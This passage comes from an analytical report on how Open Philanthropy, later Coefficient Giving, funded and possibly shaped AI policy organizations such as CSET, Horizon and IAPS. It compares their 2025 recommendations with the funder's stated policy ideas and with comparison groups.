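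It is less clear who had the idea for CSET. Good Ventures describes it as "incubated" by the 2019 grant, while Open Philanthropy credits Jason Matheny, the founding director, with assembling the team. Neither says who approached whom. A donor is unlikely to give $55 million to an organization with no track record without first talking at length with its founders, and after such talks it may be impossible to tell which side an idea came from.

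Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because of Matheny. It wrote that he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies and broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. It added that if he left, it would have to reconsider its support for CSET and its "alignment" with CSET's plans. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant later that year. By then Dewey Murdick was running CSET, and the funder already knew him because he had been on the founding team.

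Open Philanthropy listed seven other members of that team, and only one, Helen Toner, had worked for the funder. The rest came from places such as the CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the federal courts. Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025, more than six years after its launch.

Open Philanthropy also said it hoped CSET would help correct what it saw as a mistake, as well as inform the government. It thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents and could make an arms race more dangerous, and it wanted them to take those risks seriously. It took this view from *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, which Open Philanthropy had paid to publicize.

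Open Philanthropy worried that heavy government involvement in AI could be premature and harmful, and that CSET might cause it by drawing attention to the subject. This is good evidence that, at least in 2019, the funder did not create CSET to win new AI rules.

Some of CSET's later work fits poorly with the funder's hopes. CSET (2026), its annual report for 2025, describes a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". One team examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to learn how Chinese companies help the People's Liberation Army adopt AI. Another team warned that China is aggressively pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. A donor who feared an arms race might worry that such warnings would encourage one.

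The emphasis does differ, but work on China was part of the plan that Open Philanthropy paid for, since one of the goals CSET set out in 2019 was to assess technology in the countries that concern American policymakers. The contracts report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, and many people who worry about catastrophic risk favour controls on those exports.

CSET's work on jobs and science policy is further from the funder's main concern. Its workforce team built a tool that tracks where the United States trains people in AI and cybersecurity and where employers need them, and its data team maps scientific research. Other projects are much closer, such as a closed-door workshop on using AI to automate AI research. Of the four priorities Toner named for 2026, only the security and governance of frontier AI is plainly one of Open Philanthropy's subjects. The other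 three are the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, and a tool for extracting information from scientific papers.

Staff accounts suggest that CSET has a broad mission and that its researchers have considerable freedom within it. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, quotes Murdick as saying that the new money gave his researchers "more freedom to explore". In CSET's announcement of the funding, he said that it let them choose important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. Tessa Baker, then director of operations, told The Hoya that the expansion rested on Open Philanthropy's trust that CSET would pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Researchers in that position can choose almost any question about security and technology, but they probably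 can't move CSET into an unrelated field such as housing policy.

CSET may now be entering the period that best tests its independence. The 2021 money was supposed to last through 2025, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears on CSET's list of 2025 donors. The largest donors that year were Google.org and Craig Falls, who each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation were in the next band down, and the chip maker Nvidia gave less than $15,000. The list covers only new gifts, so CSET may still be spending older grants.

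The minimum amounts in the 2025 bands add up to about $2.4 million, though the total could be much higher because the top band has no ceiling. By comparison, the August 2021 grant alone was worth about $13 million a year. Other foundations have not given on that scale. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $3 million over three years from March 2022 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, and the foundation gave $275,000 for one year in October 2024.

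If Coefficient has stopped funding CSET, Toner's decision to expand work on frontier AI is modest evidence that CSET's interest in the subject doesn't depend on the grants, though it could also be an attempt to please its old funder if CSET is hoping for a renewal. CSET's choices and donor lists over the next two or three years should make it easier to tell which explanation is right.

### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

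In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Remco Zwetsloot said that the idea for Horizon came to him in 2019, while he was recruiting staff for a think tank. He met people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire, and he knew of few programmes that could train them. He got to know Open Philanthropy, which agreed to support a fellowship on a trial basis. Because he had no experience of running a nonprofit and no legal entity to receive the money, the funder also agreed to incubate the project.

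The think tank was CSET, and Zwetsloot had been on the team that launched it. He therefore noticed the problem in a job that existed because of Open Philanthropy, and he met his future funder through the same job. The idea may still have been his own, but someone with an equally good idea and no connection to the funder's earlier projects would have found it harder to get the funder to consider it.

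*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* says Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon, while Zwetsloot says he ran the project independently from the start. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because Zwetsloot appears to have designed the programme, and Open Philanthropy gave it a name, a legal home and nearly all its early money. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* puts the first year's cost at $2,869,940, covering payments to fellows and some of their host organizations, as well as other expenses.

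It is difficult to say who selected the first fellows. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, denied that the funder took an active part. But Open Philanthropy published the 2021 call for applications under its own name, received the applicants' essays, planned to pay some fellows directly, and had to approve any fellow's second term. Levine's statement could be accurate if Zwetsloot and his colleagues, who were then consultants to Open Philanthropy, made all the decisions, but applicants would still have known that they were applying to an Open Philanthropy programme.

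The wording of the fellowship's invitation changed. In 2021 Open Philanthropy wanted to help "individuals interested in our priority areas" try policy work, and sought people interested or expert in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. Its August 2022 document kept that emphasis but also welcomed ideological diversity. By October 2023, Horizon's fellowship page did not include the 2022 language.

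Horizon denies that it screens applicants for belief in long-term AI risk, and none of this wording contradicts that. Someone can be interested in the long-term effects of AI and still dismiss fears of catastrophe. Such people were probably a minority of applicants, though, because worry is a common reason for taking up the subject. If 70% of applicants are worried about catastrophic risk and the panel ignores their beliefs, about 70% of the fellows it chooses will still be worried.

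The places where Horizon advertises could have the same effect. An effective altruism jobs board lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", about three years after the first fellows started work. The board chose that label, and Horizon might describe the programme differently. But people who search that category will find the fellowship, while someone who wants to work on biased hiring software might never look there.

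The placements are more varied than the recruitment. Open Philanthropy's list of hosts for the first 15 fellows included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment, a Pentagon policy office and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group whose main concerns are close to those of Horizon's critics. One fellow helped run a federal programme that gave out free COVID tests and masks. According to Zwetsloot, others have studied how to audit AI tools for equity and how to build technology infrastructure in Africa. Fellows and hosts choose each other, and Horizon lets them decide on the fellow's work.

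These examples disprove the claim that every fellow works on catastrophic risk. But Zwetsloot chose some of them while answering criticism in an interview, and a placement is weak evidence of what a person believes. Better evidence may exist in the files from 2021, when each applicant had to write a short statement of motivation. A researcher with access to those statements could compare what applicants cared about before the fellowship with what they worked on afterwards, including applicants who were rejected.

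Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who had finished the Horizon fellowship remained in policy or public service. About two-thirds of fellows from TechCongress, an older programme that has placed 140 technologists, have done the same, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Some of the difference probably comes from selection, since Horizon looks for people willing to live on a government salary. Horizon also had far fewer alumni, and they had had less time to leave. Still, if nearly all of them stay, the choice of fellows could affect Washington for decades.

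Horizon has found other donors since it became independent. The table uses tax filings for 2022 to 2024 collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Source of recorded grants to Horizon | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures | $11.8m | 39% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5m | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5m | 22% |
| Eight other funders | $4.3m | 14% |

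The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation both manage donor-advised funds, so their names don't identify the donors. Good Ventures' founders supplied at least 39 per cent of the money, or about 86 per cent in the unlikely case that everything from those two charities was also theirs. Horizon depends less on one donor than CSET did in its first years, but outsiders can't tell how much less.

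It also has a policy of refusing donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. That would exclude a chip maker hoping to weaken export controls, but not a foundation that wants more people in government who think about catastrophic risk and has no particular bill in mind. Open Philanthropy described its purpose in roughly those terms in 2021.

Horizon has become a funder itself. When reporters asked about its role in Congress, Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) support fellows there too. Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* shows that Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the AAAS. Both programmes predate these grants and are much larger than them, and the TechCongress money may only have paid for fellows the two groups shared. But the grants make the programmes slightly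 less useful as examples of independent alternatives to Horizon.

### Foundings by other donors and at other institutions

A donor can also start a new programme inside an existing institution. RAND's technology policy training programme began in 2023 with one of the gifts that Open Philanthropy let Matheny allocate. The plan was formally his, and RAND had not needed the funder's approval to choose him as its president. But Open Philanthropy gave his record at CSET as one of its reasons for the gift, and a funder that keeps backing the same person has less need to tell him what to start. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the original CSET grant, also recommended this one.

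Foundations with quite different concerns create organizations in much the same way. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 to help make data and AI work for people and society. It committed £5 million over five years, roughly an eighth of CSET's launch grant at the exchange rate of the time. Partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute helped develop the plan, but most of the initial money came from Nuffield.

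The Ada Lovelace Institute's early work covered subjects such as facial recognition and biometric data. These involve present harms of the kind that Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to address. The institute later also took up the testing and regulation of the most capable AI models, which suggests that a group can come to that subject without a founder or funder whose main concern is catastrophe.

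The Nuffield Foundation has more formal control over the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is legally part of the foundation, than Open Philanthropy had over CSET, which belongs to a university. Anyone who thinks a founding grant compromises CSET should be at least as suspicious of the Ada Lovelace Institute, but few of Open Philanthropy's critics have raised that concern. A critic could reasonably answer that scale matters, because one British institute with £1 million a year can't bring as many people into a policy debate as a funder that pays for a think tank, a fellowship and a training programme in the same city.

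Travis Moore, a former House staffer, founded TechCongress, a congressional fellowship, because he had struggled to find experts when technical questions came up. He modeled it on the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows program, which pays for health professionals to spend a year on Capitol Hill. The foundation's money comes from the Johnson & Johnson fortune, so a donor with roots in the health industry was supplying Congress with health experts long before anyone did the same for AI.

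The TechCongress fellows' experience also supports Horizon's claim that the host office largely decides what a fellow does. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019, but she went to the Speaker's office, where she worked on rural broadband and helped write an antitrust report.

### Whether founding an organization counts as influence

Defenders of the funders can object that a grant cannot change the position of an organization that did not yet exist, as CSET did not before 2019. On this view, Open Philanthropy gave some experts a place to work, and those experts have said what they think.

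The objection is strongest for experts who already had long careers. William Hannas was the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology before he joined CSET. In 2025 he testified to a Senate committee about how China acquires foreign technology. He had almost certainly formed his main views before CSET existed, and he might well have given similar testimony from another institution. CSET gave him colleagues, data and a well-known affiliation in Washington.

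The argument that funders select people who already agree with them is weaker for people at the start of their careers. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked on CSET's reports by 2021, and Horizon's junior fellows are mostly recent graduates. Many of them probably had no firm position on AI policy when they arrived. They learned the subject from older colleagues whom the funder's grants had brought together, and some now hold views they would not have reached elsewhere. The grants therefore influenced these people, even though the organization had no earlier position to change. Any university department influences its students in the same way, so calling this influence is not necessarily a criticism.

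New organizations also change who is heard, even if no one's beliefs change. Jeff Alstott of RAND testified to a Senate subcommittee about the long-term risks of AI in September 2023, and Murdick testified alongside him. Two of the witnesses therefore worked at organizations with large grants from Open Philanthropy, and Murdick's organization existed because of such a grant. The senators could have found other people to give similar warnings, but they were less likely to find them at a Washington think tank that specialized in the subject.

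The effect can build on itself. A member of CSET's launch team started Horizon, which then paid for fellows at CSET and RAND. Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then to RAND, where the same funder gave him more money. In each case the funder could truthfully say that it had backed a qualified person with his own ideas, but it kept finding such people partly because it had paid for their earlier jobs.

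How much this matters depends on who would have advised Congress instead. According to Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, lawmakers without their own experts often rely on briefings from the companies. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships do some good but asks why Congress relies on outsiders when it could hire experts itself.

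From 1972 until the mid-1990s, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, under a board of legislators from both parties. The office cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, estimates that an equivalent today would cost closer to $100 million. That is about what Open Philanthropy gave CSET in its first three years, and a tiny share of the federal budget. If Congress had such an office again, elected members would choose many of the questions it studied, and a donor's decision to found a think tank would have less effect on what Congress hears.

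## Whether agreement on frontier risk and compute governance is explained by funding

The organizations that Open Philanthropy helped start and staff share many of its worries about AI. If its money also shaped their policy advice, they should agree with Open Philanthropy's proposals more than comparable groups do, and the agreement should be hard to explain in other ways.

### Muehlhauser's list and the grantees' advice

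The clearest public record of Open Philanthropy's preferences is a blog post by the man who ran its AI governance grantmaking. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed measures that he guessed would make an AI catastrophe less likely (reposted in full on the Effective Altruism Forum by Lizka, 2023). Among other things, he wanted the government to license frontier model development, track advanced chips and require security features on them. He called these his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's, and said he might easily change them.

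He also wrote that none of the ideas was original to him and that experts had begun drafting the details of most of them. So if an idea on his list also appears in a grantee's report, he may have taken it from the grantee. But he was sharing the list because many people had been asking him for such ideas, and some of them presumably knew that he controlled a large grant budget.

Two years later, in February 2025, the White House science office asked the public what its new AI Action Plan should contain. Many kinds of groups answered the same question at about the same time, so their responses are useful to compare. The Institute for Progress (IFP) and CSET sent recommendations, as did the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025). Eight CNAS researchers also responded, in *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*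 (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025), though CNAS itself takes no institutional positions. All four organizations had received grants from Open Philanthropy.

Two other groups serve as a comparison. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which published *Response to OSTP RFI* in 2025, is a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy and seven other donors declined to support that year. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) is a civil liberties group with some connection to Open Philanthropy, which listed it as a host for its first technology fellows.

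The table covers each group's main recommendations. It counts milder versions of an idea as agreement, such as voluntary testing where Muehlhauser wanted testing to be required.

| Muehlhauser's idea, April 2023 | Grantees that proposed a version, March 2025 | CAIP and CDT, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on frontier models | None | Neither |
| Security features on advanced chips | IFP, IAPS | Neither |
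| Tracking chips and licensing big clusters | IAPS (a pilot chip registry) | Neither |
| Licences to develop frontier models | None | Neither |
| Information security requirements | IFP, IAPS, CNAS | CAIP |
| Testing and independent audits | All four | Both |
| Research on alignment, interpretability and testing | All four | CAIP |
| Research on defensive security | IFP, IAPS | Neither |
| Antitrust exemption for safety collaboration | None | Neither |
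| Incident reporting | IAPS, CSET | CAIP |
| Clearer liability for developers | None | Neither |
| Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | None | Neither |

All four grantees supported a version of only two of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, and five of the ideas had no support from any grantee. IAPS supported seven, IFP five, and CSET and CNAS three each. CAIP supported four, more than CSET or CNAS, and its top priority, third-party security audits for advanced AI, was closer to Muehlhauser's wording on testing than anything the grantees proposed.

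These counts are rough because IAPS and IFP went into more detail than the summaries from CSET and CNAS, and a longer document has more chances to match. But the size of the grants is a poor guide to agreement here, since CSET had received about $102 million from Open Philanthropy, many times IAPS's 2025 grant, and its advice was further from Muehlhauser's list.

The advice had changed most on licensing. In 2023 Muehlhauser, Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott at RAND, and Paul Scharre at CNAS all supported it. Two years later Scharre and seven other CNAS contributors urged the government to remove regulatory barriers and take an "agile, pro-innovation approach to AI risk management". He may have changed his mind, or he and his colleagues may have left out a proposal that the Trump administration was sure to reject. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy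 and opposed sending federal AI money to states with burdensome AI rules.

In either case, the grantees' public advice moved towards what the government might accept and away from the grantmaker's list. The grantmaker may have changed its position too. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen were praising California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow safety practices but not to obtain a licence.

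### Where the grantees contradict the list

In a footnote, Muehlhauser explained why he had left some popular policies off his list. He thought the US chip export controls of October 2022 had pros and cons, although some of his own ideas might depend on them. He weakly expected subsidies for chip factories and AI research to do more harm than good, because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. He also guessed that a national research cloud, a public pool of computing power for researchers, would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models.

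The grantees disagreed with much of this. All four wanted stricter or more effective chip export controls, as did CAIP, which asked for more field agents to enforce them. IFP and IAPS wanted the controls to cover the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. CSET wanted the United States to coordinate its controls with allies and rigorously evaluate whether they worked. The grantees therefore agreed most closely on a policy that the grantmaker had deliberately left out.

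They were also more eager to speed up American AI. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones", where the government would help companies quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts in return for strong security. CNAS's researchers wanted to fast-track AI infrastructure, and CSET wanted more federal money for AI research. IFP and IAPS both supported the National AI Research Resource, a national research cloud of the kind Muehlhauser doubted. If he was right that more computing power brings danger closer, some of his grantees were advocating policies that would have that effect.

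IFP also differed from Muehlhauser on emergency controls. He thought that security features on chips might allow a remote shutdown. IFP supported research on such features but warned against insecure back doors or "kill switches" that would erode trust in American technology.

None of this appears to have hurt IFP. Its co-founder Caleb Watney has run Coefficient's US AI policy grants since July 2026. A funder that expected grantees to follow Muehlhauser's list would be unlikely to have chosen him, though by then the funder's views may have moved closer to IFP's.

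### How unusual the agreement is

A few groups could agree because everyone in Washington was recommending the same things. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) provides data for checking this. Of the 10,068 submissions the White House received, IFP selected 721 from organizations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them.

Only 194 of these recommendations, about 4 per cent, concerned export controls. They came from at most 194 of the 721 organizations, or 27 per cent. The chance that four organizations picked at random would all have raised the subject is therefore at most 0.27⁴, or about 1 in 200.

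But these four are far from a random sample. IFP found that think tanks generally focused on security and export controls, and CSET and CNAS specialize in national security. A fair comparison would be with security think tanks that take no money from Coefficient, but IFP did not sort organizations by funder. Most of the 194 recommendations also favoured making the controls stronger or more effective, so the grantees held the majority position on a subject that only a minority addressed.

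Their milder ideas were more common. IFP counted 605 recommendations on gathering evidence about AI's risks, including standard tests, incident reports and research on interpretability (how models work internally), and another 721 on security. Agreement on testing is weak evidence of a funder's influence, because many groups that the funder had never supported also wanted it.

Some groups answered the same request from the Trump administration in March 2025 without making frontier risk or chips their main subject. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to OSTP on Development of AI Action Plan* (2025) listed faster adoption of AI across government as its first priority. New America (2025) described its aims as equitable opportunity, innovation, fundamental rights and participatory governance.

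### Shared authors and sources

The four grantees did not form their opinions independently. When IAPS recommended a study of ways to verify a chip's location, it cited two reports that Onni Aarne had co-written, one for IAPS and one for CNAS. Caleb Withers, another co-author of the CNAS report, also contributed to CNAS's response to the White House.

IAPS and IFP also both drew on work by RAND researchers, who had defined security levels for protecting a trained model from theft. At level 4, a developer can withstand routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. IAPS wanted the government to write standards equivalent to levels 4 and 5, and IFP wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data centre that met level 4.

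A good idea can spread without any donor promoting it. Suppose one researcher writes a report on how to verify a chip's location, staff at two think tanks read it, and a third think tank hires the researcher. A congressional aide then hears the same proposal from three places, although only one person worked it out. This explains some of the agreement on chips better than instructions from a donor would. But Open Philanthropy funded RAND, CNAS and IAPS, so it helped pay for the places where researchers worked and read each other's reports.

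*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes four ways ideas spread among people who work on AI safety: online community-building, including career advice and web forums; forecasting of AI progress; research papers; and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, the university centre where Ahmed's collaborators worked, says that the community's members work across technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which ensures that they keep contributing to debates about AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study's findings that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a small group has disproportionate influence over policy.

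People who read the same forums and took the same career advice may well reach similar conclusions before they apply for a grant, which counts against the idea that grants changed their minds. It is a much weaker response to the charge of perspective filtering, because Open Philanthropy paid for fellowships and an essay contest, which are among the ways people enter the field.

### Evidence of danger and demand from government

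Some of the agreement could come from public evidence. IAPS cited safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic to support its proposals on testing. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had found a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards. CAIP, which had no Open Philanthropy funding, also warned that AI was increasingly able to coach people in designing bioweapons.

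Evidence of this kind is a good reason to worry about frontier models, and it probably explains why some groups took up the subject late. It can't explain why CSET took it up in 2019. It also didn't lead every group to the same priorities. CDT acknowledged the risk of chemical, biological and radiological weapons but wanted government standards to give equal attention to "current, ongoing risks", such as discrimination and systems that don't work. CDT and IAPS had access to the same facts about frontier models, but they still had to decide how much a possible catastrophe matters compared with harms that are already happening.

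Government demand better explains the interest in chips. The export controls of October 2022 came six months before Muehlhauser's list. Once they were in force, officials needed advice on smuggling, loopholes and enforcement, and think tanks that wanted to be useful had good reason to provide it. The grantees' proposals fit this explanation well. IFP pointed out that a company in most countries could import up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so smugglers could obtain 100,000 through about 60 shell companies. It proposed a much lower limit in suspected smuggling hubs, with an exception for chips that report their location. This was advice on making an existing policy work, and an official could have asked for it regardless of who funded IFP.

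But the government's demand was not entirely independent of the funder. Benjamin Buchanan, formerly of CSET, helped design the chip controls, and RAND helped draft President Biden's executive order, so a think tank that responded to those policies was partly responding to the work of earlier grantees and their former staff.

### The practical appeal of computing power

Computing power also has practical advantages for anyone who wants to regulate advanced AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave four:

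- *Detectability.* Training a frontier model often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
- *Excludability.* A seller can refuse to hand over a chip, but anyone who has a copy of a model, a dataset or an algorithm can easily share it.
- *Quantifiability.* A company can measure and report how much computing it used, and others can verify the figure.
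- *A concentrated supply chain.* A few companies dominate key steps in making the chips, so a government has only a few places to intervene.

If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and keeps them 40 per cent busy for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the training takes roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A law that applied above 10²⁵ operations would cover the model, and an inspector could check the developer's figure against its chip purchases and electricity bills. Measuring whether a hiring system is fair is harder because, as CDT noted, a quality like fairness can be measured in many ways, and different methods lead to different interpretations of how a system performs.

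Of the paper's nineteen authors, five worked at OpenAI, four at the Centre for the Governance of AI and four at the University of Cambridge. The others were at institutions such as Georgetown, Harvard and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. One author, Janet Egan, later joined CNAS and contributed to its 2025 submission. She has also written about chip exports with Lennart Heim, one of the paper's lead authors.

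The author list is more evidence of a close network, but it doesn't point to a single donor. OpenAI had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017, but by 2024 it was a large company that the policies in the paper would have restricted. The paper described mechanisms such as an international chip registry and physical limits on how many chips can work together, but its authors wrote that their views varied significantly on which of these, if any, would be desirable.

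They openly acknowledged the approach's weaknesses. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and some small, specialized models could be dangerous too. Monitoring could threaten privacy and concentrate power. They also said that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of computing power, biased them towards thinking that compute matters.

Critics outside the network have pressed some of the same points. When Muehlhauser published his list, the economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of the ideas but wrote that security features on chips looked like a proposal for "a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argued that compute governance falls short as a framework for the transition to advanced AI. Dean Ball, who then worked at Cowen's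 institution, the Mercatus Center, and at two other policy organizations, noted that many legal thresholds had missed new "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from training after the main training run. He proposed that private bodies, under government supervision, certify companies that volunteer, and that certified companies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

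Ball nonetheless agreed that frontier AI should be the main focus of policy in the short term. He argued that new dangers are likely to appear there first, and that the law can reach frontier developers more easily because there are only a few of them. He distrusts central regulators and prefers competing private ones, so his politics differ greatly from Muehlhauser's licensing proposals. But he had some contact with the compute paper's co-authors, since he thanks two of them, Miles Brundage and Richard Ngo, in his acknowledgements.

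The practical case for compute governance therefore explains why anyone who has decided to govern frontier models would find it attractive, whoever funds them. It doesn't explain why they chose to work on frontier models rather than, for example, software used in hiring. A funder's priorities are more likely to matter in that earlier decision.

### Humanity AI's grantees

Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition of foundations, has different donors, so its grants can show whether this kind of clustering is unique to Coefficient. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first grantees, 12 organizations that share $8 million, with another $10 million to follow through an open call. The AI Now Institute received $500,000 for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government. CDT received the same amount for work on civil rights and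 civil liberties, and so did TechEquity for work to hold the technology industry accountable. Data & Society is leading a $3 million project on how communities can have a say over AI.

These grantees also have common concerns, which are rights, work, communities and corporate power. CDT's advice to the White House on its AI plan concentrated on privacy, discrimination and the government's own use of AI. The four main elements CDT wanted in the plan did not include export controls or the theft of frontier models. In AI Now Institute's *Trump Unveils AI Plan That Aims to Clamp Down on Regulations*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West said the resulting plan was "written by and for tech billionaires".

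Humanity AI's grant did not cause CDT's position, because CDT sent its comments to the White House before the coalition announced the money. The coalition says each recipient had already shown it could shape the conversation on AI. It seems the coalition chose groups for work they were already doing, which is the same defence Coefficient's grantees offer. The case is less clear for AI Now, which already had money from Ford, a member of the coalition.

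Humanity AI's grantees agree less on particular policies than Coefficient's grantees, which share detailed proposals such as restricting the H20 chip. The first Humanity AI grants went to groups as different as the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists, Kinfolk Tech, which works on art and collective memory, and the Council on Foreign Relations. One reason for the weaker agreement is that the coalition funds fewer policy think tanks, so its grantees have less occasion to write detailed proposals. With only a single round of grants, it may also be too early to judge how much they agree.

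Safety and ethics researchers similarly collaborate mostly within their own camps. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers as safety or ethics by keyword and examined co-authorship. Overall, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers.

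The two communities are thus nearly equally inward-looking, even though ethics researchers are not generally known for relying on Coefficient. People who share a subject tend to work together whether or not one donor dominates their field. The study is limited as evidence about policy groups because it covers technical conferences and has no data on grants. The division is also less complete than the headline figure suggests, since 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had a mixture of safety and ethics in their work.

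Humanity AI, like Coefficient, has been criticized for what it leaves out. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) write that Humanity AI's grants go to policy research, advocacy, journalism, literacy and community engagement. To their knowledge, neither Humanity AI nor two other large public-interest funds require an independent evaluation of AI systems already in use. They found fewer than twenty published audits of such systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia over ten years, and blame a lack of funding more than a lack of skill.

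Their organization, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required them. But Deborah Raji makes the same kind of complaint about Open Philanthropy, that a rich funder is paying for a great deal of sincere work on one set of questions while another set gets too little money. Raji would probably welcome most of what Humanity AI pays for, so the objection doesn't depend on a belief in catastrophic risk.

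### Research on money in AI

Most research on AI funding measures who received money and from whom. The best-known example, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first appeared in 2020 and compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. It found that at least two large technology companies had been among the top sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conference, every year since 2015. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organizer with a current or recent tie to such a company.

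Abdalla and Abdalla believed that this money distorts research whatever the companies intend, but they did not claim to prove intent. Lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, but there was no similar collection for technology companies. The Abdallas' evidence that funding biases research came mainly from other fields. They also counted OpenAI among the large technology companies, so by their standard the paper on computing power, which had five OpenAI authors, was heavily exposed to industry.

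*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies this approach to an article in which seventeen experts called for AI policy based on science and evidence. It reports that five of them had business ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies that future rules might affect. This is a serious failure of disclosure, but it doesn't show that the five would have written anything different without those ties. The money also came from companies, not philanthropists.

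*A Genealogy of AI Safety* compares the timing of grants and publications and finds that money for AI governance came before research on it. In interpretability, research came first, and scientific attention was about 37 times what the field's roughly $1 million in grants would predict. If grants had merely followed existing interest, research would probably have come first in governance too. But a donor may fund governance early because it expects the subject to become important, and a count of publications would miss the briefings and testimony that many policy groups produce.

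No published study appears to measure whether a grant changed what an AI policy group recommends. The exposure studies don't show what recipients would have said without the money, and the studies of networks and timing don't compare individual groups before and after a grant. IFP's database gives researchers a baseline, since it records what 721 organizations wanted in March 2025, before Humanity AI's first grants and before the large increase in Coefficient's AI giving that observers expected for 2026. The next time the government asks a similar question, researchers could check which organizations had received money in the meantime and how their answers had changed.

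## What statistical studies in other fields found about donors and grantees

Researchers studying corporate charity, education, climate change and medicine have matched grant records with what the recipients went on to say or study. Their work gives some idea of how much grants might affect recipients' views on AI and how to look for that effect, but it can't settle whether Open Philanthropy changed anyone's mind.

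### Corporate grants and comments on federal rules

Before a US federal agency finalizes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, take public comments for a month or two, and consider them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) used these comments to study corporate charity. They gathered almost a million comments that organizations submitted between 2003 and 2016 and matched them with tax records of grants by large companies' foundations. They looked for years in which a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule.

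The chance of this happening was 0.175 per cent, or about 1 in 570, for a company, a nonprofit and a year picked at random from the data. If the company had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before, the chance was 1.17 percentage points higher, an increase of several times the usual rate.

That comparison shows little on its own, because drug companies tend to give to health charities and both have reasons to comment on health rules. Bertrand and colleagues therefore compared how often each pair commented together in years with and without a recent grant. Suppose a drug company and a patients' group both comment on the same rule in three of the four years with a recent grant (75 per cent) and three of the six years without one (50 per cent). Their shared interest in medicines raises both rates equally, so it doesn't affect the 25-point difference. A pair with a grant every year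 adds nothing to the estimate, even if the two comment together every year, because it has no year without a grant for comparison.

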